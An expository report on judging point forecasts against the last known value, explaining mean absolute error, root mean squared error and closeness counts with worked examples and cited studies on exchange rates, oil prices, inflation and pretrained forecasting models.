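# Judging forecasts against the last known value: mean absolute error, root mean squared error and counts of which forecast was nearer

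## Forecasts, outcomes and the last value as a benchmark

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. The simplest case is the point forecast, a single number such as next quarter's unemployment rate, tomorrow's temperature or a candidate's share of the vote. A forecaster could always just repeat the latest known value, so a forecasting method is valuable only to the extent that it improves on that. Three measures are common in this comparison. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is a similar average that gives large errors extra weight. The closeness count is the number of times the forecast was nearer the outcome than the last value was.

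Measures of this kind are used wherever people forecast the same quantity repeatedly. Economists use them to score forecasts of official data releases. The Philadelphia Fed, for example, publishes error statistics for most of the variables in its quarterly *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. Meteorologists use them to score temperature forecasts, and companies use them to score forecasts of unit sales. In election forecasting, the last value is usually the latest poll.

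### Why an error needs a benchmark

An *event* is one occasion on which someone forecast a number and the outcome later became known. The *error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast of 55 followed by an outcome of 53 has an error of −2. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) use this definition in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Others subtract the outcome from the forecast, so a forecast that was too high has a positive error. The choice makes no difference here because all three measures depend only on the *absolute error*, which is the size of the error without its sign.

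An average miss of 2 points can be poor or very good, depending on how much the quantity moves from one reading to the next. If it seldom moves by more than half a point, copying the previous reading would usually miss by half a point or less, and the model does worse than that. If it usually jumps by 10 points, an average miss of 2 is very good.

Knowing the size of the quantity helps a little in interpreting an error. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives the example of an MAE of 15 units, which is excellent for a product with average demand of 2,000 and poor for one with average demand of 30. But a quantity's size is a poor indicator of how much it changes. A share index can be in the thousands and barely change in a day, so that almost any forecast looks precise relative to its level.

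Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, found two published models whose errors were about as large as the average movement of the series they forecast. One stock-index model, which its developers called superior to earlier models, had an average error of 84, while the average fluctuation of the indices was 83. Another model had an error of 1.3% in forecasting a share price that moved by about 1.2% on an average day. The first comparison is slightly rough because the 84 was an RMSE, which can never be smaller than the MAE of the same errors, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they averaged the fluctuations. If the 83 is a plain average, the comparison makes the model look slightly worse than it should. Even so, an error of 84 is no evidence that the model could predict where the index was going.

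Meteorologists distinguish between accuracy and skill. In its guide to scoring weather forecasts, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines *accuracy* as the level of agreement between forecast and truth, and *skill* as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Forecasts may be accurate only because the weather was easy to forecast, and a measure of skill allows for that.

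Leaving out the reference forecast can mislead a whole line of research. Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, was tested by its developers on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead, but they didn't compare it with the last value. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) made that comparison in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*. At the 96-day horizon, repeating the last value gave an MAE of 0.192, against 0.279 for their own run of Autoformer and 0.323 in the original publication. At 720 days the figures were 0.694, 0.963 and 0.941. The last value was also more accurate at the two horizons in between. It required essentially no computation, while Autoformer needed hours on an ordinary processor. The last value is hard to beat on exchange rates, which is a reason to include it. Hewamalage and colleagues list eight more papers that used the same data without making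 this comparison.

One later network, FiLM, had a published MAE of 0.669 at 720 days, which was better than the last value's. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its published code five times and got MAEs between 0.798 and 0.940, all worse than the last value's.

### The last value, as known at the time

The *last-value forecast* is the forecast that the next outcome will equal the latest known value. It is also called the naïve, persistence, no-change, carry-forward or random-walk forecast. The name "random-walk forecast" comes from the random walk, a series whose next change has mean zero and cannot be predicted from its past.

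The comparison with the last value is *paired*, meaning that for every event the evaluator compares both forecasts with the same outcome and records both errors. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, give a one-event example. The last value was 105, the model's forecast was 120, and the outcome was 115, so the model missed by 5 and the last value by 10.

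Forecasts should be compared on the same events because events differ in difficulty. The Joint Working Group's guide illustrates its measures on ten days of temperature forecasts, which have an MAE of 2.8 °C. The guide does not score persistence on these data, but the score can be calculated from its observations, assuming that the days are consecutive and that each forecast was made the day before. The first day is left out because the guide gives no earlier temperature. Over the other nine days, repeating the previous day's temperature gives an MAE of 4.6 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the forecaster. The forecaster's ten-day MAE of 2.8 °C is not comparable because it includes the first day, when the forecaster made their largest error, 6 °C.

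The last value also has to be the one people had when the model made its forecast. This is easy to get wrong because official figures arrive late and are then revised. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, describes the timetable for US economic growth. The government publishes its first estimate for a quarter about a month after the quarter ends. The survey's questionnaires go out after that, and the economists reply before the first revision appears a month later. Stark's last-value forecast therefore repeats the first estimate for the previous quarter. A benchmark built from today's databases would repeat a revised figure that nobody had at the time.

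Revisions change the outcome too. Stark scored the survey's forecasts of current-quarter growth, from 1985 to 2007, against several versions of the official figure. The same forecasts had an RMSE of 1.40 percentage points against the first published version, 1.68 against the version published one quarter later, and 1.87 against the version nine quarters later. Revisions had much less effect on the survey's accuracy relative to its benchmarks, which is another reason to compare errors with a benchmark's instead of quoting them alone. The evaluator should still score both forecasts against the same version of the outcome.

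Comparing a forecast with an out-of-date last value exaggerates the forecast's advantage. When the economists in Stark's study forecast the average unemployment rate for a quarter, they already knew the rate for its first month, whereas the last-value forecast repeated the previous quarter's average. The survey was much more accurate, but a sizable part of its advantage came from that extra month, and the advantage was considerably smaller against a statistical model that also had the monthly figures.

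Failing to update the last value has a similar effect. On one monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues found that the last-value forecast had an RMSE of 37.10 when frozen at the start of the test period and 31.23 when updated with each new figure. A standard exponential-smoothing model had an RMSE of 29.93, which is 19% lower than the frozen benchmark's but only 4% lower than the updated one's.

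The model must follow the same rule and use only information available when the forecast is made. Hewamalage and colleagues tested what happens otherwise on a simulated random walk, where in theory no method can beat the last value. They split the series into slow and fast components before modelling it. When they split the whole series at once, including future values, the model beat the last-value forecast. When they redid the split at each step using only past data, the model was significantly worse. The preprint of the same paper mentions a more mundane leak, in a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run that model before midnight, so for people who work from nine to five it is effectively a same-day model.

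### Three measures on eight events

This report uses the invented data below as its running example, called the *eight-event example*. An index, measured in points, comes out each month, and a model forecasts the next reading. Each outcome becomes the last value for the following event.

| Event | Last value | Model forecast | Outcome | Error of last value | Error of model | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
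| 1 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 3 | 1 | Model |
| 2 | 53 | 52 | 51 | −2 | −1 | Model |
| 3 | 51 | 53 | 54 | 3 | 1 | Model |
| 4 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 2 | 1 | Model |
| 5 | 56 | 54 | 53 | −3 | −1 | Model |
| 6 | 53 | 60 | 52 | −1 | −8 | Last value |
| 7 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 3 | 1 | Model |
| 8 | 55 | 58 | 56 | 1 | −2 | Last value |

For event *i*, *yᵢ* is the outcome, *fᵢ* is the model's forecast and *vᵢ* is the last value. The number of events is *n*.

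The mean absolute error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the number of events:

MAE = ( |y₁ − f₁| + |y₂ − f₂| + … + |yₙ − fₙ| ) / n

The model's absolute errors add up to 16, so its MAE is 16/8 = 2.00 points. Replacing *f* with *v* in the same formula gives an MAE of 18/8 = 2.25 points for the last-value forecast.

For the root mean squared error, square each error, average the squares, and take the square root, which brings the result back to points:

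RMSE = √[ ( (y₁ − f₁)² + (y₂ − f₂)² + … + (yₙ − fₙ)² ) / n ]

The model's squared errors add up to 74, and 64 of that comes from event 6. Their average is 9.25, so the RMSE is 3.04. The last-value forecast's squared errors add up to 46, with an average of 5.75 and an RMSE of 2.40.

The closeness count is the number of events on which the model's absolute error was the smaller of the two:

Closeness count = number of events with |yᵢ − fᵢ| < |yᵢ − vᵢ|

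The count here is 6 out of 8. Unlike MAE and RMSE, it requires a second forecast for comparison. Armstrong and Collopy report it as a percentage, called "Percent Better". The M-competition and the M3-competition, two large contests between forecasting methods, included measures of this type. Hyndman and Koehler left them out of their comparison because they do not show how large the errors are.

| | Model | Last value | Comparison |
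|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.00 | 2.25 | Model 11% better |
| RMSE | 3.04 | 2.40 | Model 27% worse |
| Events on which it was nearer | 6 | 2 | Model nearer three times in four |

On the nine days of temperatures, the choice of measure hardly mattered. The forecaster had a lower MAE and a lower RMSE than the last value (2.7 °C against 5.3 °C for RMSE), and was nearer on six days, further away on one and level on two. In the eight-event example, the choice of measure determines whether to adopt the model. The model has a modestly lower MAE and is comfortably ahead on the closeness count, but its RMSE is higher, so a person who looked only at RMSE would drop it and go on copying the last value.

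## When the last value is hard to beat and when it is easy

A model's RMSE may be 5% lower than that of the last-value forecast, but how good a result that is depends on how the series moves from one reading to the next. On some series, it would be nearly impossible without luck or outside information. On others, it would be a poor result, because always forecasting the long-run average would do better.

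### Random walks

In a random walk, the next outcome is the last value *v* plus an unpredictable change *e* with mean zero. Suppose a forecaster predicts *v* + *d*, where *d* is some adjustment to the last value. The error is then *e* − *d*. Because *e* averages zero, the expected squared error is

E(*e* − *d*)² = variance of *e* + *d*²

The forecaster cannot change the variance of *e*, and any adjustment *d* adds *d*² to the expected squared error, so the best choice is *d* = 0, the last-value forecast. No other forecast from the series' own past has a lower RMSE further ahead either, although if the changes are equally variable, the last value's RMSE is twice as large four periods ahead as one period ahead, and three times as large nine periods ahead.

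The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The last value is therefore best under MAE only if the median change is zero. Take an invented index that falls by 1 point four times in five and otherwise rises by 4. Its average change is zero, so the last value is best under squared error, with an RMSE of 2.00 against 2.24 for a forecast that always predicts a 1-point fall. But the last value's MAE is 1.60, and always predicting the fall cuts that by more than a third, to 1.00.

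If the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero, their median is also zero, and the last value is the best forecast by both mean absolute error and root mean squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any apparent improvement on such a series is due to chance, which should become clear with enough data. They give stock prices and wind speed as examples of series close to a random walk, where good models often improve on the last value by only a few percent.

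A forecaster might still beat the last value by knowing something that is not in the series' past. Economists long hoped that money supplies, interest rates and trade balances would provide such knowledge about exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*. They forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted group of currencies one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Starting in November 1976, they estimated every model on the data up to that month and made forecasts, then added a month of data and repeated this until the data ended in June 1981.

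Meese and Rogoff compared the last value with forecasts from three economic models, six statistical techniques that used only past exchange rates, and a larger statistical system that combined exchange rates with the economic variables. They also compared it with the forward rate, which is the price traders agree on today for exchanging currency later. None of these generally did better than the last value on RMSE or MAE. Bad forecasts of the inputs cannot explain the economic models' failure, because Meese and Rogoff gave those models the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and the other inputs, which no real forecaster would have.

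But the test covered less than five years, which leaves only four non-overlapping periods at the twelve-month horizon. It is strong evidence against those models but weaker evidence that exchange rates are unpredictable in general. In Meese and Rogoff's follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), the models did "somewhat less badly" over a later period. In 2003, Chen and Rogoff reported an exception for the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which tend to follow the world prices of those countries' commodity exports. That helps a forecaster only if the commodity prices are predictable.

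### Series that return to an average

Many quantities do not wander like this. A warm week in April tells a forecaster something about the following week and almost nothing about the following April. A simple model of such a series has a long-run average *μ* and a correlation *φ* between successive values:

next value − *μ* = *φ* × (last value − *μ*) + shock

The shock is unpredictable and has variance *σ*². The best forecast, *μ* + *φ*(*v* − *μ*), goes part of the way back to the average. Its only error is the shock, so its mean squared error is *σ*².

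The last-value forecast misses by the difference between two successive values. The series as a whole has variance *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²), and the difference between two values with correlation *φ* has 2(1 − *φ*) times that variance. Since 1 − *φ*² equals (1 − *φ*)(1 + *φ*), the last value's mean squared error is

2(1 − *φ*) × *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²) = 2*σ*²/(1 + *φ*)

The last value's mean squared error is 2/(1 + *φ*) times the lowest achievable. The lowest possible relative RMSE, which is the model's RMSE divided by the last value's, is therefore √((1 + *φ*)/2). A forecast that always equals the long-run average has a relative RMSE of 1/√(2(1 − *φ*)).

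| Correlation between successive values (*φ*) | Relative RMSE of a perfect model | Largest possible cut in RMSE | Relative RMSE of the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.3% | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 2.5% | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 13% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.707 | 29% | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.58 |

A "perfect" model here uses the exact values of *μ* and *φ* and no data except the series' past. In practice, forecasters have to estimate both values, so the gains are smaller. If the shocks are normally distributed, the same percentages apply to MAE.

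The model from the start of this section, with a relative RMSE of 0.95, would look suspiciously good at *φ* = 0.9, where even a perfect model only gets to 0.975. The evaluator should suspect luck or a leak of future data, unless the model has information from outside the series. At *φ* = 0 the same score is bad, because simply forecasting the long-run average gets 0.71. The long-run average always beats the last value below *φ* = 0.5, so beating the last value there is weak evidence that a model is good. Relative scores can't be compared across series without some idea of how persistent each series is.

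The last value becomes easier to beat as the horizon lengthens, because the correlation over *h* periods falls to *φ* to the power *h*, which replaces *φ* in the formulas. For a monthly series with *φ* = 0.9, a perfect model cuts RMSE by 2.5% one month ahead and by 20% a year ahead. From seven months ahead, the long-run average is better than the last value. A model that beats the last value at long horizons may therefore do so only because it predicts a return to the average.

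### Noisy readings and the inflation benchmark

The last value can also be a poor forecast because each reading contains noise. For example, a jump in petrol prices or a change in a sales tax can distort a single month's inflation figure.

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, took this into account when they chose a benchmark for US inflation forecasts. A Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, and many economists at the time considered it a useful basis for forecasting. Atkeson and Ohanian compared about fifteen years of forecasts from a textbook Phillips curve, from models similar to those of the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, and from the Federal Reserve Board. None of the three was more accurate than the naive benchmark, and none predicted whether inflation would rise or fall better than a coin flip.

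The naive forecast here was that inflation over the next twelve months would equal inflation over the previous twelve. People often cite the result as a victory for the last value, but this forecast was a twelve-month average, which is much harder to beat than the latest monthly figure. Suppose that underlying inflation is constant and that each month's annualised rate differs from it by independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Using last month's rate to forecast the next year's average gives an RMSE of 3.12 points, while using the average of the past twelve months gives 1.22. A model with an RMSE of 2 points would be 36% better than last month's rate and 63% worse than the twelve-month average.

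Official statistics that are later revised raise a similar problem. The first figure for a quarter contains measurement error, and a forecast that repeats the figure repeats the error. The revised figure comes too late for forecasters to use, but an average of several first figures is a fair benchmark and often harder to beat than the latest one. The same applies to opinion polls, because the latest poll contains sampling error.

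### The month's average or its closing price

Averaging the latest price with older ones makes the benchmark worse for oil and exchange rates. Daily prices in these markets contain little measurement error and are close to a random walk, so the older prices add no useful information.

Economists usually forecast the monthly average price of oil, adjusted for inflation, and the usual benchmark has been the previous month's average. Suppose the price rises steadily from $70 to $80 during a month. The average is $75, but oil costs $80 on the last day. If the daily price is a random walk, $80 is the best forecast of next month's average. A model that uses the month's last price will beat the $75 benchmark even if it can't predict how the price will change next.

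*The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), a Bank of Canada paper, reports that using the latest high-frequency value can in theory improve accuracy by up to 45%. Existing oil forecasts did badly against this stronger benchmark. In *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) found that, one month ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the month-end price. The month-end price was also significantly more accurate than the monthly average up to a year ahead.

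Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, repeated an influential 2012 study by Baumeister and Kilian with the month-end price as the benchmark. At short horizons, no model consistently improved significantly on that benchmark. Only forecasts based on futures prices consistently did better, and only at longer horizons.

Model-based forecasts can beat the month-end price at short horizons, though. *Carpe diem* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2026) reports the first to do so, made by building daily prices into the models. In some cases this almost halved the error compared with existing versions. The weak benchmark had hidden a fault in the earlier models because both left out the same information.

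*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2025) is the most detailed test of this problem. It begins with simulated daily random walks, which are unpredictable by construction. The table shows the RMSE of the month-end value divided by that of the monthly average, when each is used to forecast a later month's average.

| Months ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
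| Simulated random walk | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Actual exchange rates between two currencies | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

When the benchmark is the last monthly average, the month-end value appears to be a 27% improvement one month ahead, even though nobody can predict the series. The month-end value also gave the right direction of change in the monthly average 74% of the time. At twelve months ahead the difference almost disappears, because being a few weeks out of date matters little over a year.

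The same paper then tests statistical models on actual exchange rates from up to 83 countries. For ordinary exchange rates between two currencies, models that used month-end or daily data had significantly lower squared error than the monthly average in 74% to 80% of countries. The same forecasts were significantly better than the month-end value in 3% or 4% of countries. The test used a 5% significance level, so luck could account for all of those.

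The same effect appears in the size of the errors for inflation-adjusted rates between two currencies. The better models improved on the monthly average, with a median relative RMSE of 0.87 or 0.88, but *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* reports that simply repeating the month-end value did as well, at 0.87.

Models did better at forecasting inflation-adjusted exchange rates against a trade-weighted group of currencies. Those using month-end or daily data beat the month-end value significantly in 41% to 56% of countries. These rates do not seem to be random walks, and using the month-end value as the benchmark makes that finding much more credible.

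Meese and Rogoff used rates from a single day each month for the pound, mark and yen, because monthly averages of a random walk rise and fall in partly predictable runs. For the trade-weighted dollar they used averages, partly because that data was easier to get. Most later studies of rates between two currencies also used single-day rates. In the Reserve Bank's literature survey, 101 of these studies used single-day ordinary rates and 14 used single-day inflation-adjusted rates, while 18 papers forecast averages. Most papers on trade-weighted rates continued to use averages, with 19 forecasting averages and three forecasting single-day rates. All the papers that forecast averages and tested them against a no-change benchmark used the previous average as that benchmark.

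### Drift, seasons and the historical mean

The last value is a weak benchmark when there is an obvious reason to expect a change, and each common reason has a simple forecast that accounts for it.

A series with a trend calls for a *drift forecast*, which adds the average past change to the last value. Consumer prices rise in most years, so a forecast of no change in the price level is nearly always too low. But the trend has to be estimated, and a bad estimate can do more harm than good. If the changes have mean *m* and variance *σ*², and the forecaster estimates *m* from *n* independent past changes, the mean squared errors one period ahead are:

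Last value: *σ*² + *m*²

Drift forecast: *σ*² + *σ*²/*n*

The drift forecast beats the last value only if *m*² is larger than *σ*²/*n*. If a share price rises by an average of 0.2% a month (*m*) and the monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3% (*σ*), *n* must be more than 225 months, or almost 19 years. Meese and Rogoff included a drift forecast for exchange rates, and it generally did no better than the last value.

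With *n* = 1, the forecaster assumes that the latest change will repeat. On a random walk, this "momentum" forecast has twice the mean squared error of the last value. A model that only copied the last value would have a 29% lower RMSE than momentum, so momentum is an easy benchmark that can make a model look good.

Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, provide a clear case. They compared futures prices for 12 commodities with the last value, a momentum forecast and a mean-reverting forecast, using monthly data from 2005 onwards. They left out months in which the futures price was within 5% of the current price, since the futures forecast is then almost the same as the last value. These were the results for wheat three months ahead:

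| Futures price divided by current price | 0.85 or less | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 1.15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of futures relative to last value | 2.47 | 1.44 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| RMSE of futures relative to momentum | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Wheat futures were worse than the last value in every column, and in one column their RMSE was about two and a half times as large. They were never worse than momentum, and in that same column their RMSE was about half of momentum's. Reporting only the bottom row, which compares futures with momentum, would make futures look like a good forecast even though the last value was better.

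Wheat was unusual. Across all commodities and horizons, the median relative RMSE against the last value was 0.70 when futures were at least 15% below the current price and 0.74 when they were at least 15% above it. When the gap was 5% to 15%, the medians were 0.97 for futures below the current price and 0.96 for futures above it. The last value was therefore easy to beat when futures prices implied a large move, typically after a supply shock, and hard to beat otherwise. Forecasters can see the gap in advance, so dividing the months this way is fair, but the good scores from months with large gaps don't represent all months. For Brent crude a year ahead, with futures at least 15% below the current price, the relative RMSE was 0.41 against the last value, 0.53 against mean reversion and 0.13 against momentum.

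The benchmark for a seasonal series should be a *seasonal forecast*, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. If a toy shop forecasts January sales by repeating December's, the forecast will be far too high every year, and any model that accounts for Christmas will look impressive by comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that they regularly find non-seasonal benchmarks used for long-range forecasts of seasonal series, even in papers at leading machine-learning conferences.

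For series that return to an average, a natural second benchmark is the *historical mean*, calculated only from readings available at the time. In the eight-event example, it is 50 before event 1, when there is only one reading, 51.5 before event 2, when there are two, and so on. Over the eight events, the historical mean has an MAE of 2.06 and an RMSE of 2.43, against 2.25 and 2.40 for the last value. The model's MAE of 2.00 is 11% lower than the last value's but only 3% lower than the historical mean's. Eight events are too few to establish which benchmark is better for this index, so it would be sensible to report both.

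An evaluator should choose these benchmarks before seeing the scores. Otherwise it is tempting to keep the one that the model happens to beat.

### Pretrained models on economic growth

Since about 2023, technology companies have released forecasting models pretrained on huge collections of time series from many fields. A user supplies the past of a new series and gets a forecast without any further training. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three families of them on New Zealand's economy: TimeGPT from Nixtla, Chronos from Amazon and Moirai from Salesforce. The models forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, for GDP as a whole and for three groups of industries, on data from 1999 to 2024. These are the errors in percentage points, with the middle-sized version of Chronos and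 Moirai:

| Forecast | MAE, GDP | MAE, services | RMSE, services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.44 | 1.18 | 2.48 |
| TimeGPT | 1.49 | 1.20 | 2.27 |
| Chronos | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| Moirai | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.18 |

TimeGPT had a slightly higher MAE than the last value. Chronos was about 15% better than the last value on GDP, but a statistical test could not rule out chance (p = 0.19). Moirai cut the MAE by two thirds (p = 0.037).

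The last value is easy to beat when forecasting annual growth rates. Each figure covers four quarters, and the next one drops the oldest quarter and adds a new one. Repeating the last figure therefore assumes that the new quarter will match the one that drops out. If quarterly growth varied unpredictably around a steady average, a forecaster with no ability to predict the economy could replace the oldest quarter with that average and cut RMSE by 29% compared with repeating the last figure. On services, Chronos cut it by 24% and TimeGPT by 8%. The assumption was especially wrong during the pandemic, when quarters of collapse and rebound entered the annual figure and dropped out a year later.

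This arithmetic can't explain Moirai's results, and there is another reason to doubt them. From 2020 to 2022, its MAE for goods-producing industries was 2.73 points, against 11.13 for the last value, although the lockdowns could not have been predicted from earlier growth figures. Moirai's training collection includes economic and financial data. If it contained these figures or others that moved closely with them, the model may have been trained on some of the information it was supposed to predict. A test on quarters published after the model's release would settle this.

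In the seven quarters from the start of 2023, after the largest swings had passed, the last value was much harder to beat. TimeGPT's MAE was more than twice the last value's for both goods-producing industries (3.85 against 1.71) and services (2.16 against 0.89).

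## What mean absolute error and root mean squared error each reward

In the eight-event example, MAE favours the model and RMSE favours the last value, because the same improvement counts differently under each. Reducing the model's miss on event 6 from 8 points to 7 would lower its total absolute error by 1, and so would reducing one of its 1-point misses to zero. The first change would lower its total squared error by 15 (64 − 49), and the second would lower it by 1. Forecasters therefore lower RMSE mostly by avoiding very large misses, even if they make more small ones. A forecaster who knows this will sometimes give a different forecast depending on the measure.

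### The best forecast under each measure

Suppose a forecaster knows how probable each possible outcome is. If they raise the forecast by a small amount *d*, outcomes at or below the old forecast end up *d* further away, and outcomes above it end up *d* nearer. The expected absolute error, meaning its average over many such events, changes by

*d* × (chance of an outcome at or below the forecast − chance of an outcome above it)

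Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than not. The expected error is therefore smallest at the median, which has half the probability on each side, however far above or below it the outcomes are.

Under squared error, distance does matter. Let *μ* be the mean of the possible outcomes, so that the error *y* − *f* is the sum of *y* − *μ* and *μ* − *f*. Since *y* − *μ* averages zero, the calculation is the same as for the random walk:

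E(*y* − *f*)² = variance of *y* + (*μ* − *f*)²

The best forecast is therefore the mean, *μ*.

Take a builder who has a 40% chance of winning a contract worth $10 million and otherwise earns nothing. The median revenue is 0 and the mean is $4 million. In millions of dollars, the possible forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 4.0 | 6.32 |
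| 4 (mean) | 4.8 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.75 |

A forecast of 0, the median, scores better on absolute error, and a forecast of 4, the mean, scores better on RMSE, although both use the same knowledge. The forecast of 0 is exactly right 60% of the time, while the forecast of 4 is certain to be wrong. But medians do not add up across events as means do, so a builder who forecasts 0 for each of 50 such bids is forecasting no revenue, when the expected total is $200 million.

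Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean for the next day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The asset's distribution was heavily skewed, with a median less than half its mean, so a constant forecast near zero had about the same MAE as the true mean. Gneiting also added a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but forecast the median, and that forecaster's MAE was 0.86.

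The statistician lost on MAE only because nobody had told her to forecast the median. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either disclose the measure beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and then use a measure that suits it. Surveys often do neither and ask only for a "best prediction", so one economist may report a mean and another a median. *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, states the problem in its title.

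The mean and the median coincide when the possible outcomes are symmetric, as in a normal distribution. They can differ when the outcomes are skewed, and sales of slow-moving products are an extreme case. *Error measures* gives three examples with average demand of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period, all following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. In all three the median is zero. For the product that averages 0.6 units, forecasting zero every time gives an MAE of 0.60 and an RMSE of 0.98, while forecasting the true average gives an MAE of 0.66 and an RMSE of 0.77. A shop that chose its forecasting method by MAE might therefore choose one that always forecasts zero, and never stock the product.

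The same mismatch can arise when software fits a model to past data. The software adjusts the model to minimize an average error, and if that error is squared, the model learns to forecast means. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing papers that scored every method on MAE but trained the new method on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error. Part of the new method's lead in such a comparison may come from this difference in training, and retraining the competitors on absolute error would show how much.

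### What the gap between MAE and RMSE measures

The variance of any list of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Apply this to the absolute errors. The average of their squares is RMSE², and their average is MAE, so

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The variance here divides by *n*, not *n* − 1. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, attributes RMSE's greater sensitivity to outliers entirely to the variance term. It also suggests plotting MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of the absolute errors on the other. A forecast's RMSE is then its distance from the origin, by Pythagoras' theorem.

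Since a variance is never negative, RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every miss is the same size. There is also an upper limit. Squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives all the squared errors plus a set of cross-products, none of them negative. The sum of the squared errors is therefore at most the square of the sum, which means *n* × RMSE² ≤ (*n* × MAE)². Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives the full range:

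MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √*n* × MAE

RMSE reaches the upper limit when one event accounts for all the error and every other forecast is perfect.

In the eight-event example, the gap is wide for the model and narrow for the last value:

| | Model | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Standard deviation of absolute errors | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| RMSE | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| RMSE divided by MAE | 1.52 | 1.07 |

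The model's miss of 8 on event 6 accounts for the difference. That miss makes up 50% of the model's total absolute error and 86% of its total squared error.

The ratio in the bottom row summarizes how uneven the misses are, and *Root mean square error or mean absolute error* (2022) recommends in its subtitle reporting it along with the two measures. For eight events, it can range from 1 to 2.83. Over many events, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero give a ratio of about 1.25. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, gives about 1.41.

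Real forecasts often have higher ratios than either. In *Overlay dx*, Ngo, Chamli and colleagues (2026) tested several standard models on air pollution in Beijing. A nearest-neighbours model, which forecasts from the most similar cases in the past data, had an MAE of 27.7 and an RMSE of 43.8. Linear regression had 32.0 and 47.4. Nearest neighbours was 13% better on MAE but only 8% better on RMSE, because the sizes of its errors varied more relative to their average. Its ratio of RMSE to MAE was 1.58, against 1.48 for linear regression. A ratio that high can come from a few extreme events or from mixing calm periods with volatile ones, and telling which requires looking at the individual errors.

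### Bias and variance

The same rule about variances, applied to the errors with their signs, splits the mean squared error in a different way:

RMSE² = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The mean error is the forecast's *bias*. A forecast that is always too low by the same amount has bias and no variance, and someone who notices can correct it by adding a constant. Variance is harder to remove because doing so requires knowing which forecasts to raise and which to lower.

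*Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias, and its mean squared error of 1 is all variance. A forecast that rises and falls with demand but is always half a unit too low has a mean squared error of 0.25, all from bias. The biased forecast is more accurate, and adding half a unit to it would remove the error entirely.

In the eight-event example, the model's errors average −1.00, so its forecasts were a point too high on average. Its mean squared error of 9.25 is the sum of a squared bias of 1.00 and a variance of 8.25. Forecasting a point lower every time would have reduced its RMSE from 3.04 to 2.87 but left its MAE unchanged at 2.00, because it would have made four misses a point larger and four a point smaller. The correction would also have been dubious, since the whole bias comes from event 6 and the errors on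 the other seven events add up to zero.

Minimising squared error removes bias, at least for a forecaster who has the probabilities right, but minimising absolute error may leave the forecasts biased. For example, the builder who always forecasts 0 has the lowest possible MAE, but those forecasts are too low by an average of $4 million.

### The dispute over which to prefer

Squared error is more common in scientific papers, and absolute error is more common in business. Gneiting looked at the 2008 volumes of four leading meteorology journals and found 109 papers that summarised forecasts with an average score. Squared error appeared in 98 of them and absolute error in 19. In a business survey published in 2007, 36% of respondents used absolute error and 9% used squared error.

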